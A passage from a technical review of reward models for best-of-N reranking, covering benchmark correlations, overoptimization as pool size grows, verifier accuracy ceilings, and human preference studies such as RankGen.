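A correlation across scorers depends heavily on which scorers the researchers include. A benchmark can easily separate a good reward model from a terrible one, but a developer usually has to choose among several reasonably good ones.

Malik and colleagues published results for 17 reward models, including three that they trained on reversed preferences. One of those three picked the right answer only 6% of the time, far below chance. Across all 17 models, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the best-of-16 result is 0.91, but it falls to 0.65 without the three reversed models. Among the remaining models, two that scored 67.1 and 65.8 on the benchmark made picks that averaged 50.0 and 49.2 on the tests, while the picks of two others that scored only 60.0 averaged 53.6 and 52.2.

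The 0.87 figure also comes from reward models with a wide range of scores, so it probably overstates how well the benchmark distinguishes between good models.

The 14 better reward models also have scores on other benchmarks, including RM-Bench, which reuses RewardBench's prompts but varies the style and length of the answers. The published figures give these correlations:

| Benchmark | With best-of-16 results | With PPO results |
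|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.88 | −0.29 |

PPE does best here, but its correctness part had an advantage because it shares a mathematics test and an instruction-following test with the seven tests used to measure the results. The order of the benchmarks in the table is also uncertain because the sample is small. With 14 reward models, a correlation of 0.65 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.88.

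### Reranking and reinforcement learning need different checks

The negative correlations in the last column mostly reflect how well each reward model matched the language model in training. They do not mean that accurate reward models are harmful. Nine of the 14 reward models came from the same family as the language model and were trained on similar prompts. After PPO with any of these nine, the language model averaged 59.5 to 60.7 across nine tests, although the reward models' benchmark scores ranged from about 50 to 69. The other five came from a different family or were trained on different prompts. They had high benchmark scores, but the language model averaged only 54.5 to 58.5 after PPO with them.

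The reward model with the highest benchmark score of the 17 also had the best result in best-of-16, but PPO with it raised the language model's average only from 54.1 to 54.5. Malik and colleagues therefore suggest that developers training a language model should adapt the recipe of a leading reward model to their own set-up, instead of using that reward model as it is.

Much of the apparent conflict between the studies disappears when best-of-N and reinforcement learning are considered separately. In both studies that tested the two methods, benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-N results better than reinforcement learning results. Wen and colleagues expected this, because best-of-N only chooses among existing answers and is more stable than training. Kim and colleagues focus on the learning signal that a reward model gives to a language model, so their criticism of benchmarks applies more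 directly to training than to reranking.

The PPE paper also compares the benchmark's scores with results after reinforcement learning. This comparison helps in choosing a reward model for training, but in the results above, the reward models that worked well for training were often not the ones that worked well for reranking. For a developer choosing a reranker, the best-of-N evidence therefore deserves more weight.

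### The best-of-N evidence is mostly about checkable answers

Six of the seven tests that Malik and colleagues used for best-of-16 have answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, working code and short facts. A scorer succeeds on these by telling right answers from wrong ones. The seventh, AlpacaEval 2, uses an LLM judge to compare open-ended answers. Choosing the best of several correct and competent essays is a different task, and an average over all seven tests is weak evidence of how well a scorer does it.

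Results from Wen and colleagues also suggest that accuracy does not carry over well from one kind of prompt to another. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two lists, to see how well accuracy in one category predicted best-of-N gains in another:

| Accuracy measured on | Gains on mathematics | Gains on code | Gains on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
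| Code | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Difficult chat | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

For mathematics and code, benchmark accuracy in the same category best predicted gains. Accuracy on ordinary chat predicted gains on mathematics poorly, and even for chat prompts it was less useful than accuracy on difficult chat. For reranking stories, a benchmark of stories or similar writing, such as WritingPreferenceBench, is therefore a better choice than an overall average that includes mathematics and safety.

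The choice of generator matters too. Malik and colleagues tried stronger generators, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but more of their 16 answers were correct, so it mattered less which one a reward model picked. They chose Tulu 3 8B SFT because its answers varied more in quality. This was a sensible way to compare reward models, but the result comes from a generator whose output reranking had plenty of room to improve.

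### A high correlation can go with a tiny gain

A correlation across scorers shows whether higher benchmark scores go with better results, but not whether those results are good. Suppose three scorers have benchmark accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and recover 2%, 4% and 6% of the possible gain on a developer's prompts. The correlation is 1, even though the best scorer misses 94% of the possible gain.

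Recovery can also have almost no correlation with benchmark accuracy when every scorer is a good reranker. If three scorers all recover between 60% and 62%, for example, the small differences between them may be mostly noise. A developer deciding whether to use reranking at all needs to know the recovery itself.

### Small studies with strong claims

Some newer benchmarks cover tasks closer to ordinary writing, but the evidence that they predict best-of-N results is thin.

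*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a scorer can pick the answer that suits a particular user. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's stated needs and one that avoided them. Human raters found both kinds generally good but gave them very different marks for meeting the user's needs. Six reward models then chose among 16 answers by a very small generator, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and a larger Qwen model graded the choices.

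Across six reward models, the Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts results in use, partly because two earlier personalised benchmarks had correlations of only 0.09 with best-of-16. But with six models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers point out that they measured each model's accuracy on roughly 1,000 questions per subject, to within about 3 percentage points. That makes the individual accuracies reliable, but the correlation is still calculated from only six models.

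The result depends heavily on one of the six, the smallest InternLM2 reward model. It had the lowest benchmark accuracy, averaging 54%, barely better than guessing. Yet it came second in best-of-16, with an average grade of 0.219, compared with 0.226 for the winner and 0.136 for the generator without reranking. A developer would probably have rejected it because of its accuracy. Leaving it out raises the correlation from 0.26 to 0.70, so the data are compatible with both a useful benchmark and a nearly useless one.

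Zhou and colleagues had four generators each write 16 replies to every prompt, and reward models picked from the replies. The paper reports a Spearman correlation of 0.70 between the results and scores on its counselling benchmark, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. Its p-values imply that the comparison covered nine reward models. Swapping two models in a ranking of nine can be enough to produce a difference of that size, so the study gives little reason to prefer the specialised benchmark.

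The larger problem is that the study measured quality by how similar each chosen reply was to the original counsellor's. It used BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the wording of two texts, so a good reply that took another approach could get a low score. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that BERTScore does not fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate, but they consider it good enough for comparing reward models.

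The benchmark also treats the original counsellor's reply as the right answer. A reward model that favours replies resembling the original counsellors' would do well on both the benchmark and the supposedly independent check, which may account for part of the correlation. Three licensed therapists reviewed the benchmark's labels on a sample of 200 pairs and agreed with 86%, 92% and 94% of them. This supports the labels, but therapists did not judge the replies that the reward models picked in the best-of-16 test.

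### Using a benchmark to make a shortlist

Benchmarks are still an easy way to rule out bad scorers and find a few worth testing. Malik and colleagues recommend theirs as a guide for choosing an existing reward model for best-of-N, and their results support this, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

The most accurate scorer on a benchmark may not be the best choice, so it makes sense to keep several. Wen and colleagues ranked scorers by their actual gain, noted where the most accurate one placed, and averaged the reciprocal of that rank. The average would be 1 if that scorer always gave the largest gain, and 0.5 if it always came second. For best-of-N it was 0.63, so the most accurate scorer was usually near the top but often not first.

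They also tested ways to make a benchmark better at predicting best-of-N gains. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the Spearman correlation between accuracy and gains slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66. For a fixed total number of answers, having more answers per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. Calibration error, which measures how far a scorer's stated confidence is from its actual accuracy, barely predicted the gains, with a correlation of 0.17.

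Surprisingly, taking all the test answers from the model that would later supply the candidates did not help to rank the scorers. The correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.75 for the original mixture of answers in RewardBench. A public benchmark with answers from many models may therefore be good enough for making a shortlist.

A benchmark score cannot show how much a shortlisted scorer would improve the text chosen for a developer's own prompts. Measuring that still requires testing the scorer on candidates from the developer's own generator.

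## Does quality keep rising as the reranker chooses from more candidates?

A larger pool contains better texts, but also more that the scorer overrates. If the scorer's errors are all moderate in size, quality keeps rising, though each extra candidate adds less than the last. If a few errors are very large, the gain can disappear or turn into a loss.

### Why the shape of the error matters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that when a score is the sum of quality and an independent error, both normally distributed, a higher score always predicts higher quality. This is why the gain in the normal model described earlier flattens as N grows but never falls.

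Rare, large scoring errors have a different effect. Suppose quality averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and for 99% of texts, scores have a within-prompt correlation of 0.5 with quality. The other 1% contain something that earns a very high score, such as a confident reference to an invented source, but their quality is 0.20. The reranker picks such a text whenever the pool contains one.

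| N | Chance of a flawed text in the pool | Average quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.54 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.53 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.42 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.23 |

Reranking works with four candidates but does worse than a random pick with 64. A developer who tested the scorer on 50 pools of four would expect to see the flaw only about twice, and could easily attribute it to bad luck.

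*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) simulated best-of-N with pools of up to 65,536 candidates. In most of the simulations, quality varied twice as much as the error, so the score was usually a good guide to quality. The chosen candidate's quality rose steadily with N when the error was normally distributed, but was never significantly better than average when the error followed a Lévy distribution, whose extreme values are so large that its variance is infinite.

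The error in these simulations was independent of quality, so the gain could not fall below zero. Reranking does worse than a random pick only if the texts it overrates are also worse than average, as in the table.

The Lévy distribution is an extreme case. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers rewards whose extreme values are common, but less common than under the Lévy distribution, and bounds the reward that best-of-N can reach by a power of log N. It concludes that best-of-N avoids the severe collapse that can occur when developers train a model against such rewards. The bound limits how fast the reward can grow, but quality can still fall while the reward slowly rises.

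### How far best-of-N moves from the generator

The pool size, N, can be used to calculate how far the texts the reranker returns are from those the generator usually writes. Let $u$ be the share of the generator's texts that score below a given text. The reranker picks that text only if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. Since any of the N candidates could be the one picked, best-of-N multiplies the text's probability by $N u^{N-1}$.

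The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the texts that the reranker returns. For those texts, the average of $\log u$ is −1/N, so

$$D_N = \log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Measured in nats (using natural logarithms), the divergence is 0.64 for N = 4 and 3.17 for N = 64. It depends only on N, so a perfect scorer and one that gives random numbers shift the output distribution equally far from the generator's. The formula assumes that scores never tie. If all scores tied, the divergence would be zero.

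The multiplier is never larger than N, which limits the damage. Texts that make up 1% of the generator's output can make up at most 4% of the picks with four candidates. With 100 or more candidates, the limit is at least 100%, so it offers no protection.

### The rise and fall in experiments

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) tested this on GSM8K, their set of grade-school math problems. They generated 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a 6-billion-parameter verifier to predict the mark. On new problems, accuracy rose as the verifier chose from more solutions, up to 400, and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to longer searches eventually finding solutions that fool the verifier. In most of their tests they used 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit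 with a modest amount of computation.

Gao and colleagues then measured how quality changed with the number of candidates. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They used each small model for best-of-N and recorded the gold scores of its picks.

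The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's own score continued to rise. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, this curve fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $R$ is the gain over the generator's average text, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The researchers chose the formula using pools of up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for pools of up to 60,000.

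The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which means four times the divergence. Because divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, the fall is slow. If the peak came at N = 64, the formula would give these results:

| N | Divergence (nats) | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 70% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 87% |
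| 60,000 | 10.00 | 40% |

On this curve, going somewhat past the best N lowers quality only slightly, although it wastes computing time. The decline is not always this gentle. Quality falls much faster in the earlier example, where 1% of texts have a flaw.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the part of the curve after the peak, where a higher score means strictly lower quality. Gao and colleagues point out that independent normal errors cannot produce such a decline. They think the main cause is that selection picks texts unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may always have been better in training, so the reward model keeps favouring longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

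Quality held up better when the reward model was larger or had more training data, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Selection improved the output of a 6-billion-parameter generator less than that of a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but quality peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the gold scorer was another reward model. Two such models may make similar mistakes, so a small reward model may agree with the gold scorer more than it would agree with people. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any difference between what labellers mark as better and what people want.

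These two studies used models of GPT-3's generation, but the same pattern appears with newer ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, generated up to 512 answers per question with Llama 3.2 3B and chose among them with a reward model from 2023. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. With two small reward models from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 family, accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell. All of these models are small, so the results do not show where quality would peak with a leading scorer.

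### The ceiling for yes-or-no verifiers

Some verifiers only accept or reject an answer, as a set of software tests does. Let $p$ be the share of the generator's answers that are correct, $t$ the true-positive rate (the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts) and $f$ the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that it accepts). A random answer is correct and accepted with probability $pt$, and wrong and accepted with probability $(1-p)f$. The accuracy of accepted answers is therefore

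$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}.$$

Suppose $p$ = 0.2, $t$ = 0.9 and $f$ = 0.1. Of 100 answers, 20 are correct, and the verifier accepts 18 of them. It also accepts 8 of the 80 wrong answers, so 18 of the 26 accepted answers, or 69%, are correct. Generating more candidates cannot raise this figure, because the number of candidates does not appear in the formula. It only makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one.

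*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that returns a random accepted answer and counts it as a failure if the verifier accepts none. For such a system, the success rate is the ceiling multiplied by the chance of at least one acceptance. In the example, the verifier accepts each answer with probability 0.26, so

$$\text{success} = 0.69 \times \left(1 - 0.74^N\right).$$

| N | Pool contains a correct answer | System returns a correct answer |
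|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 59% | 48% |
| 16 | 97% | 69% |
| 64 | almost 100% | 69% |

Rejecting more wrong answers raises the ceiling much more than accepting more correct ones. If the verifier accepted every correct answer, the ceiling would rise only from 69% to 71%. If it accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 10%, the ceiling would be 96%.

The ceiling also depends on how hard the problem is. With the same verifier, it falls to 16% if only 2% of the generator's answers are correct. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan examined this effect in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used the ordinary tests from the benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier, and much larger sets of hidden tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct.

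Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. For some of these models, even the programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so they could not match it by this method however many attempts they made. Programs that passed only the ordinary tests also had worse style, such as names that broke the conventions in the prompt.

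Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong program does harm. They gave a correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty between 0 and 8 for an accepted but incorrect one, and gave 0 if no program was accepted. When errors carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even though they set no penalty for computing time. If the penalty was larger than the value of a correct program, the best number could be zero.

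Such a low optimum is possible because problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the generator's answers are correct 50% of the time on half the problems and 1% of the time on the rest. The verifier is the same as before, and the system returns the first answer that it accepts:

| Attempts allowed | Correct answers returned | Wrong answers returned | Net value if an error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
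| 1 | 23% | 7% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 41% | 18% | 0.23 |
| Unlimited | 49% | 51% | −0.02 |

The verifier soon accepts an answer to most of the easy problems, so later attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where most accepted answers are wrong. Without a penalty for errors, additional attempts never do harm. The optimal number of attempts is therefore low because of the penalty, not because the number of correct answers falls.

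The programming study used human-written tests and models from 2024 and earlier, so its exact figures may not apply to current systems. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

### Why small pools do not predict large ones

Most rerankers give a range of scores, which a developer can turn into yes-or-no verdicts by choosing a threshold. Each threshold has a true-positive rate and a false-positive rate, and the ROC curve plots the first against the second for every threshold, starting from the strictest. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that for questions with right and wrong answers, this curve and $p$ determine the accuracy of best-of-N on a given prompt.

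Write $T(F)$ for the true-positive rate at the threshold where the false-positive rate is $F$. Any of the N candidates could be a wrong answer that wins. The chance that a particular candidate is wrong is $1-p$, and each of the others scores below it with probability $(1-p)(1-F) + p(1-T(F))$. Averaging over all the possible positions of the wrong answer gives

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - (1-p)\,N \int_0^1 \big[(1-p)(1-F) + p\,(1-T(F))\big]^{N-1} dF.$$

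For N = 2, the gain over a random pick is $p(1-p)(2A-1)$, where $A$ is the area under the whole ROC curve. This area is the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one. As N grows, only the start of the curve matters, because the winning scores are the very highest. If the curve starts at zero with slope $k$, accuracy approaches

$$\frac{pk}{pk + (1-p)}.$$

This is the ceiling for a yes-or-no verifier with $k$ in place of $t/f$.

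Two verifiers can therefore perform equally well in small pools and very differently in large ones. Suppose again that 20% of answers are correct. One verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, while another accepts 80% of correct answers and no wrong ones. The system picks at random among the accepted answers, or among all answers if the verifier accepts none. With two candidates, both verifiers give 33% accuracy. With 16, the first gives 69% and the second 94%.

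Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy can fall as the number of candidates, N, grows only if the scorer's ROC curve is non-concave, meaning that over some range of scores, a higher score makes an answer less likely to be correct. They also prove that results from small pools are compatible with almost any result in very large ones. If a scorer's accuracy does not approach 100% as N grows, another scorer could match it as closely as desired up to any chosen N and then approach 0%, and a third could do the same but approach 100%.

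They tested the theory with models from the Qwen3 and Llama families as generators and scorers. For individual GSM8K questions, they generated and scored 1,000 answers each, and the theory's predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. On one question, the scorers gave almost identical results with up to three candidates and then diverged. Over the whole of GSM8K, a scorer with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion in small pools, but a noticeable gap opened in larger ones.

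They also compared best-of-N with rejection sampling, which generates answers one at a time and stops when a score passes a threshold. Rejection sampling was more accurate for the same average number of answers, because it stopped early when a good answer came quickly. The advantage disappeared as the number of answers grew, and both methods approach the same limit on accuracy.

### Is best-of-N a poor rule?

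Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that it is, if the aim is to maximise average quality. They assume that the scorer's mean squared error on the generator's ordinary texts is $\varepsilon^2$, and compare the reranker with an ideal source of good texts. Leaving out constants, they show that the average shortfall is at most

$$\frac{R\,C \log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

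Here $R$ is the highest possible quality, and $C$ measures how rarely the generator writes the good texts. If the ideal source produces only texts from a set that makes up one in 50 of the generator's outputs, $C$ is 50. As $N$ grows, the first term falls because the pool is more likely to contain a good text, while the second rises because the pool is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one.

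The square root of N comes from errors concentrated in rare texts. Suppose the scorer is exact except for one text in N, which it overrates by $e$. The mean squared error is then $e^2/N$, so $e = \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. If the root-mean-square error $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the scorer overrates that text by 0.10 when N is 4 and by 0.40 when N is 64. About 63% of pools of 64 would contain at least one such text.

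Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N does lose this much in some cases. Even with the best choice of N, its shortfall can be of the order of $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method has a shortfall of the order of $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. These are worst cases, and a real scorer may do much better.

One alternative to best-of-N picks a text at random instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. It gives more weight to texts the further their scores exceed a cut-off, and another setting limits how strongly it can favour any text. Its performance therefore can't fall below a guaranteed level, however large the pool. On GSM8K, its accuracy did not fall as N grew, while best-of-N's did.

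Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to both the goal and the measure of error in the earlier paper, which Block co-authored. Reward models learn from comparisons, so there may be no true numerical quality for the score to match. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the text that best-of-N picks. They therefore measure the scorer by how often it orders two ordinary texts wrongly, and the result by its win rate against the generator's own texts.

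Sriraman and Block prove that, on these terms, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal in both its win rate and the number of candidates it needs. The alternative from Huang and colleagues can do arbitrarily worse. But Sriraman and Block agree that too large an N can lower quality, and they propose their own modification to prevent this.

The two results are compatible because win rate ignores how much better or worse a text is. Suppose the generator's ordinary texts all have a quality close to 0.50, and a reranker returns a text of quality 0.55 90% of the time and a worthless text, of quality 0, the other 10%. Its win rate is 90%, but its average quality is 0.495, slightly below the average for a random pick. Win rate is more natural when readers can only say which text they prefer, and average quality matters more when a single very bad text does real harm. Neither result supports making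 N as large as the budget allows.

### Penalising unfamiliar texts

Yu and colleagues tried to stop the decline by lowering the scores of unusual texts. They trained a small network to reproduce part of the reward model's internal calculations on ordinary answers from the generator. The network is less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. They subtracted a multiple of this error from the reward to get the corrected score.

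They trained the network only on GSM8K and also tested it on MATH-500, a harder set of mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
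| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The correction added 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K at N = 512 and removed most of the decline. It also helped a great deal on BigBench-Hard, but accuracy there still fell 7.5 points from its peak.

In the last row, however, the best method on two of the three sets ignored the reward and picked the most typical answer. The reward model was evidently a poor guide on those two sets, so much of the improvement may have come from relying on it less. All three sets also have definite answers. A typical answer to a mathematics problem may well be correct, but the most typical essay may just be bland, so the results are weak evidence that the correction would help with prose.

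### Drawing the curve from one labelled pool

Quality with small pools doesn't predict quality with large ones, so a developer has to measure it at the pool sizes of interest. Gao and colleagues estimated the whole curve of quality against pool size from one large pool per prompt, which avoids generating and labelling a new pool for every size. They credit the estimator to a 2021 paper by Nakano and colleagues.

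Label all M candidates for a prompt and rank them by ascending score. Now imagine drawing a random subset of $n$ candidates. Candidate number $i$ wins if the subset includes it and if the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ candidates below it. The probability of this is

$$w_i(n) = \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{M}{n}},$$

where $\binom{M}{n}$ is the number of ways to choose $n$ items from M. If $q_i$ is the quality label of candidate $i$, the expected quality of best-of-$n$ is

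$$\hat{Q}(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{M} w_i(n)\, q_i.$$

The four sentences about the sky make a small example. In ascending order of score, they are D, C, A and B, with qualities 0.68, 0.69, 0.90 and 0.70. Of the six possible pairs, C wins one, A wins two and B wins three, so

$$\hat{Q}(2) = \tfrac{1}{6}(0.69) + \tfrac{2}{6}(0.90) + \tfrac{3}{6}(0.70) = 0.765.$$

Using the scores in place of the quality labels gives the average score of the pick:

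| n | Average score of the pick | Average quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.743 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 0.765 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 2.10 | 0.700 |

The score keeps rising as the pool grows, but quality peaks at two candidates and then falls, because the reranker picks B more and more often. One prompt is weak evidence, so the developer should average the curve over many prompts. Ranking the candidates by their labels instead of their scores gives the curve for perfect selection, and comparing the two curves gives the recovery at each pool size.

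The estimate is least reliable for the largest pools. The top-scoring candidate has a weight of $n/M$, so at $n = M$ the result for each prompt depends on a single label. M should therefore be several times the largest pool size being studied. Neighbouring points on the curve also share most of their labels, so the curve can look smooth even when the estimate is imprecise. To get a confidence interval, the developer can resample whole prompts with replacement and recalculate the curve each time.

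If several candidates have the same score, each should get the average label of the tied group, which is equivalent to breaking ties at random. Otherwise, the order in which the software lists them could change the result.

When labels are expensive, evaluators can skip labeling most of the low-scoring candidates. With $M = 64$ and $n = 16$, the 16 highest-scoring candidates carry 99.5% of the weight. A random sample of the whole pool still needs labels, because the gain is measured against a random pick.

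## Do human readers prefer the text that a reranker picks?

Readers have usually preferred reranked text to ordinary output from the same generator, but how strongly varies widely. The results are clearest for older generators whose ordinary output often became incoherent. With generators from 2024 and 2025, the preference ranges from slight to fairly strong, depending on who the readers are and what the chosen text is compared with.

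Even a perfect scorer's pick would lose some comparisons. Suppose a reader compares the best of N texts with one additional text from the same generator. Each of the N + 1 texts is equally likely to be the best, so the additional text wins with probability 1/(N + 1). A perfect scorer therefore has a win rate of 80% with four candidates and 98% with 64. Disagreement among readers lowers these limits.

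### Early tests on summaries and web answers

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had a language model with 1.3 billion parameters write summaries of Reddit posts. A scorer, either one of three reward models or the word-overlap measure ROUGE, picked one summary from each pool of up to 2,048, and paid labelers judged the picks. Quality peaked at a smaller pool size and a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, even though ROUGE compares each candidate with a human-written summary of the same post and the reward models were not given one.

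The training data probably helped the reward models. About 12,000 of the 65,000 comparisons used to train the final versions included a summary that an earlier reward model had picked by best-of-N. The final versions were therefore trained on texts with unusually high scores, which ordinary preference data lack.

The researchers also trained their labelers closely. Labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. The test therefore shows that a scorer can learn what a well-trained group likes and pick summaries that suit that group. Readers with other tastes might have liked the picks less.

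In the paper's best-known result, labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a conventionally trained model ten times as large. This is indirect evidence for reranking, because Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-N reranking and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality when their average reward was the same.

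*WebGPT* (2021) tested this directly with a 175-billion-parameter language model that answered questions using a web browser. In 68% of comparisons, people preferred the answer that a reward model ranked highest out of 64 to a single answer from the same language model. That is a solid improvement, but well short of the 98% that a perfect scorer could reach if readers always agreed. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model improved the answers only slightly, and added little on top of reranking.

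### RankGen: matching a passage with its continuation

Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *RANKGEN*, ran the fullest early test on open-ended prose. Their scorer, RankGen, is a 1.2-billion-parameter model that measures how well a passage continues the text before it. It learned from existing documents, with no human ratings. For each opening of up to 256 words, the right answer was the passage that really came next, and the training used two kinds of wrong answer:

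- Passages from elsewhere in the same document. These are fluent and often mention the same people or subjects, but they do not follow from the opening.
- Continuations by a language model. These usually stay on the subject, but they may repeat themselves or invent things.

RankGen converts the opening and each continuation into vectors, and the score is their dot product, which is larger when the vectors point the same way. If $p_i$ is the vector for an opening, $c_i$ the vector for its true continuation and $g_j$ the vector for a generated one, the model assigns the true continuation the probability

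$$P(c_i \mid p_i) = \frac{\exp(p_i \cdot c_i)}{\sum_j \exp(p_i \cdot c_j) + \sum_j \exp(p_i \cdot g_j)}.$$

Training raises this probability. Each sum covers a batch of 1,536 passages from one document, so the true continuation is compared with 3,071 wrong ones. If every wrong continuation scored 0, the true one would need a score of 8.0 to have a probability of 50%.

The reranker whose picks readers later saw was trained on books, Wikipedia, news and other web text. It scored the true continuation above a random passage from the same document 98.7% of the time for books and 97.3% for Wikipedia, while people chose correctly 94.5% and 91.0% of the time. When the alternative was a generated continuation, the reranker scored the true one higher 86.2% of the time for books and 81.3% for Wikipedia.

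For reranking, Krishna and colleagues generated 20 continuations of each opening and kept the one with the highest score. They first measured the results with MAUVE, an automatic metric that compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human-written ones. The averages cover four generators, each continuing both books and Wikipedia articles:

| Method | Average MAUVE |
|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 77.3 |
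| Most probable of 20, according to a language model | 65.2 |
| Most word overlap with the opening, of 20 | 79.7 |
| Highest RankGen score, of 20 | 83.4 |
| RankGen with beam search | 85.0 |

Beam search uses the scorer on unfinished text. The generator writes several short extensions, RankGen keeps the two best partial texts, and the generator extends those. In the best set-up, each extension was 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so a 128-token text went through about seven rounds of selection. This set-up took 5.9 seconds per text, compared with 2.5 seconds for reranking 20 complete texts and 0.8 seconds for a single sample.

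### What the readers preferred

Krishna and colleagues hired readers for the human test. All but one were English teachers or writers, and none was a computer science researcher. Each reader saw an opening of 200 to 250 words and two continuations of 80 to 100 words in random order, without knowing which method had produced each continuation. They chose the better continuation and explained why in one to three sentences. Three readers judged each of the 200 pairs, 100 from each of two generators.

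| Generator | Majority preferred RankGen | Individual choices for RankGen | All three readers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 81.0% | 75.1% | 54% |
| T5-XXL | 68.0% | 64.3% | 47% |
| Both | 74.5% | 69.8% | 51% |

With 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the overall figure is about 68% to 81%, so the preference is clearly real. Agreement between readers was moderate, with a Fleiss's κ of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). All three readers agreed on 51% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin.

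Most of the reasons readers gave for choosing RankGen's text concerned the link between the opening and the continuation. Of all the reasons, 37.7% mentioned relevance to the opening, 31.6% continuity or flow, 6.8% a lack of contradiction with the opening, and 4.7% a closer match in style. One reader, for example, rejected a continuation of a nineteenth-century story because it sounded too modern. Only 19% of the reasons concerned the continuation by itself, such as better common sense (8.0%) or less repetition (4.7%).

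RankGen thus improved the quality it had been trained to measure. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how well RankGen would choose between essays that all stay on the subject and differ in insight or style. The choice of readers may also have favoured RankGen. Applicants had to pass a test that asked them to distinguish true continuations from passages elsewhere in the same document, and about half failed. Those who passed were good at noticing continuity, which was also one of RankGen's training tasks.

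### What the RankGen test leaves open

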